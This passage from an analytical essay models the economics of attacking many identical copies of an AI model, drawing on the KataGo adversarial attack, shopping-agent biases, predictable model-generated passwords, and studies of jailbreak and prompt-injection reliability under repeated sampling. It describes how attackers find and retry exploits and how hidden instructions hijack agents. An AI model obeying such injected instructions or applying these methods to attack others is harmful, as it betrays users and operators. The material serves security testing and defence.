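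The assumed discovery cost is high by past standards. Allodi (2017), in *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation*, infiltrated an underground market and found exploits for ordinary software selling for $150 to $8,000. At $8,000, the attacker in the example would need only about 2,800 copies. Allodi also found that high prices discouraged large-scale use, which is consistent with attackers weighing costs in roughly this way. The prices may understate D, however, because a seller can sell the same exploit to several buyers and charge each of them less than it cost to find.

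Discovery costs explain why attackers have mostly ignored products with few users. Carlini and colleagues note that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users probably costs much less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. They argue that attacking such small products will become worthwhile because language models will find flaws in them cheaply. In the example, cutting D to $5,000 lowers the break-even point to about 1,700 copies.

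Language models can also raise g, because an attacker can use them to look for what is most valuable in each victim's files. Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. A language model found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool, for roughly $60 to $100. That is 40 to 67 cents per employee, which is more than the 10 cents assumed for c but far less than a gain of $10.

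### Dividing the copies among several models

Now suppose the 100,000 copies are divided equally among several models with no flaws in common, so the attacker has to pay the discovery cost again for each model. With four models, each has 25,000 copies and is still worth attacking. With ten, each has only 10,000 copies, and none is worth attacking because it would cost $50,000 to bring in $29,000.

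| Number of models | Copies of each | Profit from attacking one model alone | Transfer needed for the attack to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | $240,000 | not applicable |
| 4 | 25,000 | $22,500 | none |
| 5 | 20,000 | $8,000 | none |
| 6 | about 16,700 | –$1,700 | about 4% |
| 10 | 10,000 | –$21,000 | about 11% |
| 20 | 5,000 | –$35,500 | about 16% |

Adding models doesn't reduce the victims' losses until attacks become unprofitable. An attacker with enough money and time to find an exploit for each of five models would still take $300,000 from the victims, the same as with a single model, but would keep only $40,000 after costs. With a sixth model, the attacks would no longer be profitable and the victims would lose nothing. A customer who sees no benefit from adding a second or third supplier may therefore be judging too early.

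The last column drops the assumption that the models have no flaws in common. Suppose an exploit found on one of ten models also works on the other nine, at a fraction t of its original success rate. The attack then pays if

10,000 × $2.90 + 90,000 × ($3t − $0.10) > $50,000

which is true once t is above about 11%. The exploit would then succeed in only 3.3% of attempts on the other nine models. More models raise the threshold, but never above 20%. If an exploit keeps a fifth of its success rate on every other model, it pays however many models share the market. Whether real exploits transfer this well is the subject of a later section.

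In 2008, Adam O'Donnell used a similar calculation to predict when criminals would start writing malicious software for Apple's Macs, but they did so at a lower market share than he predicted. He assumed that antivirus programs blocked 80% of attacks on other computers and that Mac users had no such programs. If f is the share of computers that are not Macs, an attacker does equally well from both groups when 0.2f = 1 − f. This gives f = 5/6, so Macs would become attractive at about 17% of the market. But in April 2012, when their share was about 11%, a program called Flashback infected around 700,000 of them, as Rik Farrow recounted in *Musings* (2012), a column in the magazine ;login:.

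O'Donnell told the reporter of an article on MacSurfer that antivirus programs had become better than he had assumed. With a detection rate of 93%, his equation puts the threshold at 6.5%. He also acknowledged leaving out the cost of learning to attack a new system and treating all computers as equally valuable.

The break-even number of copies is just as sensitive. If s is 10% instead of 30%, the break-even number rises from 17,200 to about 55,600, and dividing the 100,000 copies between two models is enough to deter the attack. But if s stays at 30% and D is $5,000, even ten models are each worth attacking, for a profit of $24,000 per model. Anyone using the formula should try the whole plausible range of each value, especially D, before relying on a number of models to deter attackers.

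### What the calculation leaves out

The formula allows the attacker one attempt on each copy. Lohn (2026) observes in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that a worm's repeated attacks on one target typically all fail or all succeed, so further attempts would add little. But an attack on a language model may succeed on the third attempt after failing on the first two. If attempts on a copy are independent and the attacker can continue until one succeeds, each copy yields g − c/s, or about $9.67. The break-even point falls to about 5,200 copies, and using ten separate models no longer deters the attacker. The section on random sampling covers how reliably exploits work again in practice.

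Operators can lower s by adding checks outside the model, such as a filter on outgoing payments. Three independent checks that each stop half of the attacks would reduce the success rate from 30% to 3.75%. One attempt on each of the 100,000 copies would then no longer cover the discovery cost. This works because, as Lohn calculates, each extra independent defence multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs. If the checks run on the same weights as the assistant, though, they may all miss the same attack. An attacker who can retry freely would still profit, but would need about 27 attempts per success instead of three or four, and each attempt is another chance for somebody to notice.

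Detection can matter more than the number of copies. Suppose each attempt has a probability d of alerting the developer, who then fixes the flaw immediately. The attacker gets 1/d attempts on average, so if each attempt earns $2.90, the attack loses money when d is above about one in 17,200, even if there are a billion copies. Herley notes that scalable attacks are conspicuous because they reach so many people, but an attack on a language model may go unnoticed until someone finds that money is missing.

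In practice, owners take time to install patches, so Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, model the number of vulnerable machines as shrinking exponentially. They cite evidence that patching 90% of machines can take more than six months. At that pace, half would still be vulnerable after nearly eight weeks. An attacker who reaches 1,000 copies a day would break even in 17 or 18 days if no copies were patched, and somewhat later if owners were patching at this rate.

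Allodi and colleagues also predicted that attackers would keep using an old exploit as long as it brought in enough, instead of paying to develop a new one. They tested this on records of two million attack signatures from the security company Symantec. A further attack did not become more likely to use a new vulnerability than the old one until about 800 days after the first attack. The records date from 2013 or earlier, and by the paper's calculation, attackers should switch sooner if vulnerabilities become cheaper to find.

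Some attackers may wait before using an exploit. ITPro's *Researchers create cyber attack strike time formula* describes work by Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev on whether to save an exploit until the stakes are high or use it before somebody discovers the flaw. A model with no recorded attacks may therefore have a flaw that an attacker is waiting to exploit.

Attackers may also be unable to collect from everyone they could deceive. The attacker in the example needs about 5,200 successful thefts to break even. Herley explains that banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves recruit "money mules", people who receive stolen money and send it on in a way the bank can't reverse. Each mule is useful only once or twice, so the supply of mules, not of stolen passwords, limits this kind of theft. Someone who had tricked thousands of AI assistants into making payments would face the same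 limit.

Competition reduces each attacker's profit, just as dividing up the copies does. If five attackers each pay $50,000 to find the same flaw and share the 100,000 copies equally, each makes $8,000. If a sixth joined, all of them would lose money. But the victims lose $300,000 whether one attacker takes it or six do, and attackers who do not know about each other may all go ahead.

The biggest omission is that a fix, like an exploit, has a one-off cost and works on every copy. A developer who spends $50,000 looking for flaws therefore pays 50 cents per copy if there are 100,000 copies and $5 if there are 10,000. Ten developers with a tenth of the market each would have to spend ten times as much in total to search all their models equally well. A fix prompted by one attacker also stops any others who have found the same flaw, which Lohn also leaves out of his calculations. The saving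 depends on timing. If the developer finds the flaw before anyone uses it, the fix prevents the whole $300,000 loss. If the developer finds it only after the attacker has reached half the copies, victims have already lost $150,000 and the attacker has made a profit of $95,000.

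## How to check whether copies are more alike in their weaknesses than people

The case for worrying more about copies of a model than about human staff depends on people's weaknesses overlapping less than those of copies. The clearest evidence about copies comes from the board game Go. Researchers found a flaw using their own copy of a Go program, and one of them then exploited that flaw to beat a stranger's copy.

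### A flaw in every copy of a Go program

Go players take turns placing stones on a board, and each tries to enclose territory and capture the other's stones by surrounding them. KataGo is the strongest Go program that the public can download. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacking program to beat it. The attacking program could query a copy of KataGo about any position but could not read its weights. It learned only from its own moves, and it used KataGo's network to predict replies when planning a move. It trained against early, weaker versions of KataGo first, then against the strongest one.

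The first attacking program won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass when the rules for computer Go gave the attacker more points. The researchers added a rule against such passes, and the program lost all 1,000 of its next games. They then repeated the training against the repaired KataGo and found a more serious flaw. The new program gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

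KataGo chooses moves by combining its network's evaluations with a search through possible continuations, whose size is measured in "visits". At 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best human players, yet it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to this cyclic attack. At 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on good consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the attacking program took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

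KataGo learned by playing against itself, and rings rarely form in such games, so becoming a strong player did not rid it of the flaw. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, KataGo's developer suggested that the network had learned a simple way of judging whether a group of stones is safe, which works in more than 99.9% of cases. In a later comment on *Beyond the Board*, the developer added that what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well enough to rings. A flaw that almost never shows in normal use can therefore still make a program lose nearly every game to an opponent who aims for it.

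One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the game records and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. On the Go server KGS, this player won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot unconnected with the research team. The player also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. By comparison, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 after receiving a two-stone advantage. Most insiders had thought even one win would be a success for Shin, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report.

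The attacking program did much worse against other Go programs, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. But human players using the same strategy beat both of these programs, as well as FineArt and Sai. The attacking program had adapted to the details of KataGo's play, but a person who understood the strategy could adjust it to a new opponent. A test that only replays a fixed exploit on other models can therefore miss a weakness that they share.

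### What retraining achieved

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions where the attack was already under way. The original attacking program gradually stopped working, and by May 2023 it lost all 50 games against a new version of KataGo that used only 32 visits per move. But after further training against the new version, the attacking program won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

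Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In the first, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the second, they built a new Go program that used a vision transformer instead of a convolutional neural network like KataGo's. A convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighbouring areas, and KataGo's developer had suspected that this made rings hard to recognise.

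| Network under attack | Defence | Games won by a newly trained attacker | Visits per move by the defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | None | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Practice on ring positions | 47% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | More such practice | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Practice on newer attacks as well | 56% | 65,536 |
| Modified KataGo | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
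| New program | Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

More visits make the defender harder to beat, so the results in the last three rows are worse for the defence than they look. The transformer's losses make it unlikely that convolutional networks are the cause. The remaining part of the developer's explanation is that self-play produces too few rings to learn from.

After nine rounds of retraining, the modified KataGo usually beat every earlier attacker. Retraining also made new attacks require more computing, since one new attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. However, Tseng and colleagues could always find a variant that worked, often using a small fraction of the computing spent on the defender. To a human player, the variants look nearly the same and are about equally easy to resist. A developer who checks a repair by rerunning the old exploit may therefore conclude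 that a flaw is gone when most of it remains.

### Shopping agents with the same bias

Copies can also share a weakness in how they choose, which a seller can exploit without breaking into anything. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock online shop in which an AI agent sees eight products in two rows of four and buys one. They randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each.

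Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all chose products in the top row more often, but GPT-4.1 chose more often from the first column, Claude from the middle two and Gemini from the two on the right. If all eight products were identical, Claude would choose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row.

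The researchers also worked out how much a position is worth in money. In their model of the agent's choices, the top row adds a fixed amount to a product's appeal, and a higher price reduces the appeal in proportion to the logarithm of the price. The price increase that exactly cancels the advantage of the top row is

price increase = exp(row effect / price sensitivity) − 1

For GPT-4.1, the row effect was 1.045 and the price sensitivity was 1.612, so a seller in the top row could charge GPT-4.1's users 91% more without losing sales. The same calculation gives 113% for Claude and 17% for Gemini.

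Sellers who can't get into the top row can still change their wording. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description without inventing features, and compared 200 simulated purchases before the change with 200 after it. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. Market share didn't change significantly in three quarters of the cases, but the largest gain was 23.6 points. A seller with access to the same model can run such tests privately and publish only a description that works. If agents running on GPT-4.1 made 100,000 purchases of a product type, the average gain would give the seller about 5,600 extra sales.

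Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how large a price increase added wording could offset. They showed models two equivalent products, added a sentence such as a best-seller claim to one, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. Across 113,472 trials with seven models, six kinds of added wording won at least 95% of choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. With the strongest, a seller could charge $121 for headphones and still win half the choices against an equivalent pair at $100.

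Their method also shows how a test can miss a bias. If a model always picks the first option and the tester puts each product first half the time, the model picks each product 50% of the time and looks indifferent between them. To detect the bias, the tester has to count choices by position as well as by product.

These gains partly depend on other sellers not doing the same. Buecheler and colleagues cite work on search assistants in which recommendation rates fell for all products as more sellers manipulated their pages. Buyers may still lose if their agents pay attention to wording instead of quality. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how agents choose between software tools and found that verifiable claims had no more influence than empty praise. Praise even drew some agents to tools that could not do the job.

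The size of the effect in a whole market is less certain. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) simulates buyers with a shared position bias, but it assumes that position can add 1.30 to a product's appeal, while differences in quality and price together change it by only about 0.15. The simulation therefore can't show how strong the bias is in practice.

Instructions from the user do little to reduce position bias. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position, the effect hardly changed, and it persisted when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page. A shop or tool directory can do more by showing the products in a different random order to each agent, as *Advertising to Agents* recommends. Each agent is still biased, but no seller can count on getting the favoured place, and the agents' mistakes no longer all benefit the same product.

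Replacing a model can also reverse a bias overnight. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference moved from the bottom row to the top. Human shoppers' habits also change, but millions of people don't reverse theirs on the same day.

In other respects the agents resemble people. Allouah and colleagues point out that human shoppers also favour products near the top and respond to a shop's endorsements. The agents' sensitivity to price was close to published estimates for people. But the researchers did not run the experiment on people, so it does not show whether a group of shoppers would vary more than repeated runs of one model.

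### How far people's failures overlap

Wang and colleagues let the public play their attacking program on the Go server KGS for a month. The program had beaten KataGo in 97% of games, but over more than 2,300 games on KGS it reached a rank of only about 17 kyu, a novice's level. One of the researchers, a novice, also beat it. People clearly do not share KataGo's flaw. The test doesn't rule out other weaknesses that people might share, though, because the program had trained only against KataGo and predicted its human opponents' moves as if they were KataGo's.

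A fairer comparison would give the same set of inputs to many people and to many runs of a model, and record how often each input causes a failure. The failure correlation between two people, or two copies, that receive the same input is then

r = (variance of the failure rates across inputs) / [p(1 − p)]

where p is the average failure rate. As with copies, r is 0 if every input fools the same share of people, and 1 if each input fools either everybody or nobody. The formula works for people even though they differ from each other, as long as the tester picks them at random.

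Phishing trials, in which a company sends its own staff fake scam emails, come close to this design. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran ten such campaigns over eight months with more than 19,500 employees of a US healthcare organisation. The least successful message, about an email password, got 1.8% of recipients to click on its link, while the most successful, about holiday policy, got 30.8%. No mixture of messages with click rates in this range could give a failure correlation above about 0.19.

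That is well below 1, but it is high enough for criminals to profit. In the worked example of an attacker's profit, the assumed success rate against copies of a model was 30%, almost the same as the best of these messages achieved against people. One script can therefore exploit a large group of people. The attack on KataGo differed mainly in losing so few games.

The failures were also spread widely across the staff. About 10% clicked on a link in the first month, and by the eighth month more than half had done so at least once. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) reports a lower figure of 32% in a 15-month trial with over 14,000 employees of another company. An attacker who sends enough different messages can eventually fool many people, but cannot easily tell in advance which message will work on whom.

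Some human weaknesses are much more uniform. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease. When the description gave the number of lives saved, 72% chose the safer programme, but only 22% did when it described the same outcomes by the number of deaths, a difference of 50 percentage points. In a test of GPT-4 that Buecheler and colleagues cite, it admitted 78% of candidates when asked whom to reject and 37.5% when asked whom to admit, a difference of about 40 points. The tasks are too different for a precise comparison, but the results are not evidence that people vary more than a model in their response to framing.

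Visual illusions are another example. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, most people see a line with outward-pointing arrowheads as shorter than an equal line with inward-pointing ones, even after measuring both. But when Segall, Campbell and Herskovits tested people in many societies in the 1960s, they found that the illusion was strong in some and very weak in others.

People also differ in how consistent their preferences are. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) gave over 1,000 Dutch adults 25 choices each about how to divide money between two risky assets, then checked whether any stable set of preferences could explain each person's choices. Consistency varied widely between and within social groups. A trader who wanted to profit from these inconsistencies would have to discover each person's separately, but could study one copy of a model and use the result on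 the others.

### The same questions for people and for a model

Psychology surveys allow a more direct comparison of how much answers vary among copies and among people. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) repeated 14 studies from a large psychology project with GPT-3.5 in place of the human participants. They could not analyse six of them because the model gave the same or nearly the same answer on almost every run. The questions covered topics on which human participants disagree, such as politics and moral judgement. In one follow-up test, the model's answer did not change even when the researchers described a different respondent before the question.

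GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, but newer models also repeat themselves. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and compared the replies of many models. A single model tended to give similar replies to the same request, and different models often resembled each other. The researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most replies compared time to a river or a weaver.

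These results show that a model's answers can vary less than people's, but similar answers are not necessarily wrong or exploitable. Copies of an AI tutor, for example, should all give the same answer to a sum. The results matter for security because if a model answers a question the same way on nearly every run and that answer is wrong, nearly every copy will get it wrong, and r will be close to 1 for questions of that kind.

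The shopping experiments by Allouah and colleagues show the same narrowing in choices. In some product categories, the agents concentrated on a few products and never bought certain brands, even though the products' positions changed from trial to trial. But the models differed. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. A market served by all three models would have more variety than one served by a single model, though perhaps still less than a market of people.

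### Why an attacker learns more from a copy

The contrast between copies and people is strongest for unusual flaws. Every person probably has some weakness that nobody else shares, but looking for it is rarely worth an attacker's time because it would give access to only one victim. Mass fraud therefore relies on weaknesses that many people have, such as worry about holiday entitlements. Every copy of a model shares even its unusual weaknesses, such as KataGo's blindness to rings, so an attacker who finds one can use it as widely as a fraudster uses a common human weakness.

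An attacker can also search a model for weaknesses much more thoroughly than they could search a person. The program that beat KataGo practised against an opponent that never learned from its defeats. A person would become suspicious, bored or better at the game long before the search was complete. A fraudster can try messages on thousands of people, but will learn only what works on many of them.

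People can learn a defence from a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues note that it is easy to tell novice Go players how to resist the cyclic attack, while KataGo kept losing to new variants after more than a year of practice on such positions. But explanations and training don't always help people much. Knowing about an illusion doesn't remove it, and in the trial by Ho and colleagues, employees who received training after clicking on a fake message had a failure rate only 1.7 percentage points lower than those who received none.

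Warnings may help more than training. Lain and colleagues gave employees a button for reporting suspicious emails and found that the reports let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly. Employees who noticed a scam could protect those who would have missed it. This works because people differ in what they know. An accountant may recognise a false invoice that a new colleague would pay. If a thousand copies of a model receive the same false invoice with the same instructions, they all have the same chance of noticing it. If that chance is close to zero, probably none of them will report it.

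## How to test whether random sampling protects the copies

When copies of a model receive the same input, each is equally likely to produce a given reply, and random sampling only determines which ones do. If an attacker sends 10,000 copies an input that works 30% of the time, the attack will nearly always succeed on between 2,900 and 3,100 of them, though nobody can predict which ones. Sampling therefore protects the copies only to the extent that it makes the reply the attacker wants rare. To measure how rare that reply is, a tester has to repeat the same input many times.

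### Passwords that models make up

In the simplest case, the attacker sends nothing to the victim's copy and only has to predict what it wrote. People sometimes ask a chatbot for a password, and coding agents sometimes make one up while setting up a server. For *Vibe Password Generation* (February 2026), the AI security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password in 50 new conversations, using the same short request each time. It got only 30 different passwords, and one of them came up 18 times.

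The passwords looked strong. Several strength meters rated one of them at about 100 bits, which would make it as hard to guess as a number picked at random from 2^100 possibilities. A rating like this depends on what the password looks like. With 70 possible characters in each of 16 positions, the calculation is

16 × log2(70) ≈ 98 bits

This is correct if a random number generator picked each character independently, with all 70 equally likely, but a language model's probabilities are far from equal. The most common string made up 18 of the 50 passwords, so someone who guesses it for another password produced the same way has about a 36% chance of being right the first time. That is equivalent to −log2(0.36), or about 1.5 bits.

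With only 50 samples, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 50%. The result also depends on the set-up. In another Irregular test, reported by NDTV, Claude gave 23 different passwords in 50 attempts, and the most common was a different string that appeared 10 times. Irregular ran the main test without the Claude app's system prompt, so the most common password may be different for users of the app.

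Irregular estimated the strength of the Claude passwords at 27 bits by measuring how much the character in each position varied and adding up the results. This is much higher than 1.5 bits, partly because adding up the positions ignores how their characters depend on each other. Entropy is also an average over all the passwords, while an attacker starts with the most common one. If a generator picked evenly among 2^27 passwords, the first guess would succeed less than once in 100 million attempts.

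Counting repeats can fail to show that a model's passwords are predictable. The security company GitGuardian followed up Irregular's work by collecting 200 passwords from each of 40 models. Only 35% of those from Claude Opus 4.6 were unique, but the GPT-5 models never repeated one. Irregular had used the token probabilities that OpenAI makes available to estimate the strength of a GPT-5.2 password at about 20 bits, although it looked like more than 120. Twenty bits corresponds to about a million equally likely passwords. A sample of 200 from a million would contain a repeat only about 2% of the time, so a tester who looked only for repeats would probably conclude that the passwords were random.

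Raising the temperature did not solve the problem. In Irregular's main test, at a temperature of 0.7, Claude gave its most common password 36% of the time. It gave the same password in all ten attempts at 0, and in two of ten at 1.0, the highest setting it accepts. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish 20% from 36%, but at either rate the password would be far too easy to guess.

The wording of the request mattered more for coding agents, which can run a proper random number generator. Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, usually ran one when Irregular asked it to "generate" a password, but the model made up the password itself when asked to "suggest" one. Google's Gemini command-line agent behaved the same way. In longer tasks, the user may never mention a password. Some agents often generated one properly when asked for a "secure" database server, but could invent one when asked for a server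 and then a user account. A tester should therefore check how the agent obtained the password, because it may look the same either way.

GitGuardian also looked for such passwords in real code. It built a statistical profile of each model's passwords and compared these with 34 million passwords that appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026. It classed 28,000 (about 0.08%) as generated by a model and judged that the problem was not widespread.

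The count could be too high or too low. If the classifier mistook one ordinary password in 1,200 for a model's, it would wrongly flag 28,000. The count could be too low because GitGuardian set strict thresholds, left out xAI's models because their passwords resemble weak human ones, and could see only passwords that people had published. At least some cases look genuine. Of about 8,700 code changes containing a password that GitGuardian attributed to an Anthropic model, 41 named Claude as a co-author. An attacker may have a high chance of success against each target, but there are probably few targets so far.

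### Exploits that work only sometimes

Most exploits have to make a copy do something, and an exploit that has worked once may fail the next time. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured this reliability on models of that time in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They took jailbreaks that had succeeded once and sent each one 100 more times. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse.

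| Model | Reliability at temperature 1 | Reliability at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| Mean of the six | 28.6% | 32.8% |

The paper gives the averages as 32% and 47%, which do not match its own results for the six models. No model gained more than 8 percentage points at temperature 0, so no way of weighting them could produce a gap of 15 points. The means in the table suggest that reliability was about 30% at either temperature. (The section on transfer covers how often attacks from a 2026 competition worked again.)

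Low reliability partly results from how attackers find exploits. Someone who tries many inputs and stops at the first success will often find an input that worked by chance rather than one that usually works.

A reliability of 30% has two consequences. An attacker who sends the exploit once to every copy reaches about 30% of them, so sampling spares the other 70%. But if the attacker can keep trying the same copy, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is

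1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance of success per attempt. With p = 0.3 and ten attempts, this is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. The attempts are independent only if each starts in a fresh session. If the attacker repeats a request in the same conversation, the earlier refusal becomes part of the input and changes the probabilities.

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), by Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, the formula gives about a 60% chance of at least one success in 90 attempts, even when each attempt has only a 1% chance. They also sent 50 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. An AI judge found no harmful answers when they sent each request once, but when they sent each request 100 times, it found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests.

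### Why an average misleads

The formula requires the chance of success for one particular exploit, but testers often have only an average over many. Suppose half of a set of exploits work 60% of the time and the other half never work. The average is 30%, but ten attempts with the same randomly chosen exploit succeed only about half the time, because repeating an exploit that never works doesn't help.

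Real sets usually lie between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities with two parameters, α and β. For a large number of attempts N, the expected share of harmful requests that get through at least once is then about

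1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The smaller α is, the more requests have a chance close to zero and the more slowly the share rises. In the table below, the middle column uses α = 0.3 and β = 0.7, values chosen to give an average of 30%. About 35% of the exploits then work less than 5% of the time, and the rest range up to nearly 100%.

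| Attempts | Every exploit works 30% of the time | Chances spread widely | Half work 60% of the time, half never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 46% | 47% |
| 10 | 97% | 62% | 50% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 81% | 50% |

Feng and colleagues found that 100 attempts per request were enough to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts to within about 2 percentage points on average. A simpler method was off by 12 points. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth.

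When success rates vary, repeating an attack always helps less than it would if every rate equalled the average, so putting the average into the simple formula gives an upper limit on what repetition alone can achieve. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), hidden instructions made an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet carry out five harmful tasks, with an average success rate of 57%. If every task had that rate, the chance of 25 attempts all failing would be less than one in a billion. The average rose only to 80% after 25 attempts, so some tasks must have been much harder than others.

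A success rate above the ceiling for repeated attempts shows that the attacker did more than repeat the same injection. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with fixed injections and then with an attacker who had up to 64 attempts and could revise the injection. Depending on the agent, the fixed injections worked on 0.49% to 4% of tasks and the revised ones on 31% to 95%. For GPT-5.5, the rate rose from 0.49% to 65%. Repeating an injection 64 times at 0.49% could have reached 27% at most, so revision must account for much of the increase. For Sonnet 5, the rate rose from about 2% to 31%, which is below its ceiling of 73%, so we can't tell from these figures alone whether the increase came from luck or revision.

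The average can also understate the threat from an attacker who has several exploits. The attacker can try each exploit ten times on their own copy and discard those that never work. An exploit that works 60% of the time would fail all ten trials only about once in 10,000 tries. The attacker can then send an exploit that passed to everyone and reach 60% of the copies instead of 30%. The test results carry over to the victims' copies because they have the same weights. Testing does not help if the difference comes from the victims' set-ups, for example if half of the operators use a system prompt that blocks the exploit.

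### What changing the temperature does

At temperature 0, a given input should either always work or never work, except when small rounding differences between runs change the output. When Hughes and colleagues sent jailbreaks again, most either kept working or kept failing. If a set of exploits had an average reliability of 30% at this setting, three in ten would succeed against every copy, and the rest would fail against every copy no matter how often an attacker retried them.

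At higher temperatures, more inputs work some of the time. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested 100 harmful requests at a range of temperatures in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. The average success rate on a single attempt hardly changed except at the highest settings, but the success rates of individual requests took many more values at higher temperatures. Raising the temperature can therefore reduce the failure correlation between copies without reducing the expected number of failures. In the example where half the exploits work 60% of the time, the correlation is 0.43, compared with 1 if the same average came from exploits that always or never work. A lower correlation limits how many copies a single message can work on, but gives an attacker who can retry a better chance of success.

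Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often chance changes a model's decision to refuse. Four small open-weight models responded to 876 harmful requests five times at each of four temperatures, and an AI judge classified the replies. At temperature 0, the verdict varied across the five runs for 5% to 12% of requests, depending on the model. At temperature 1.0, it varied for 13% to 24%. The differences at temperature 0 come partly from rounding and partly from the judge.

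The AI judge that scores the attacks can distort the results. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counted a jailbreak as successful only if an AI judge called the result harmful ten times out of ten. This lowered success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The drop disappeared when the judge's temperature was set to 0, so it came entirely from the judge changing its verdicts. The temperature of the model under attack moved success rates by up to 18 points, but in no consistent direction. The test set had only ten requests, so each one counted for 10 points.

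A judge's mistakes also accumulate when a tester repeats a request. If a judge wrongly calls 1% of harmless replies harmful, then 100 harmless replies to the same request will produce at least one false success 63% of the time. In the test by Nguyen and colleagues, the AI judge found a success for half the requests after 100 attempts. A cruder check, which counted any reply without a standard phrase of refusal as a success, found one for every request, but some of those replies were incoherent or unrelated to the request.

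### When randomness helps the defender

CAISI notes that repeated attempts matter when they take the attacker few resources. Randomness helps the defender when a failed attempt uses a lot of resources, is noticed, or gets the attacker blocked. If a login page locks an account after five wrong guesses, it protects a password chosen uniformly from about a million possibilities (20 bits), since five guesses succeed about five times in a million. The same lockout does little for the Claude password, which an attacker would guess on the first try 36% of the time.

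Suppose successful attacks go unnoticed, but each failed attempt has a probability d of alerting the developer, who then fixes the flaw. If an attempt succeeds with probability s, the expected number of successes before the fix is

s / [(1 − s) × d]

With d = 20%, an exploit that works 90% of the time succeeds 45 times on average before the developer fixes it. One that works 30% of the time succeeds about twice. Cutting reliability to a third therefore reduces the number of victims by about 95%, because fewer attempts succeed and the developer has more failures to notice. But if nobody notices failures, d is zero and the attacker can continue indefinitely.

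A failed prompt injection may go unnoticed, unlike a wrong guess about memory. To benefit from randomness, an operator therefore has to make failed attacks visible, for instance by recording every request for a tool that the task didn't need.

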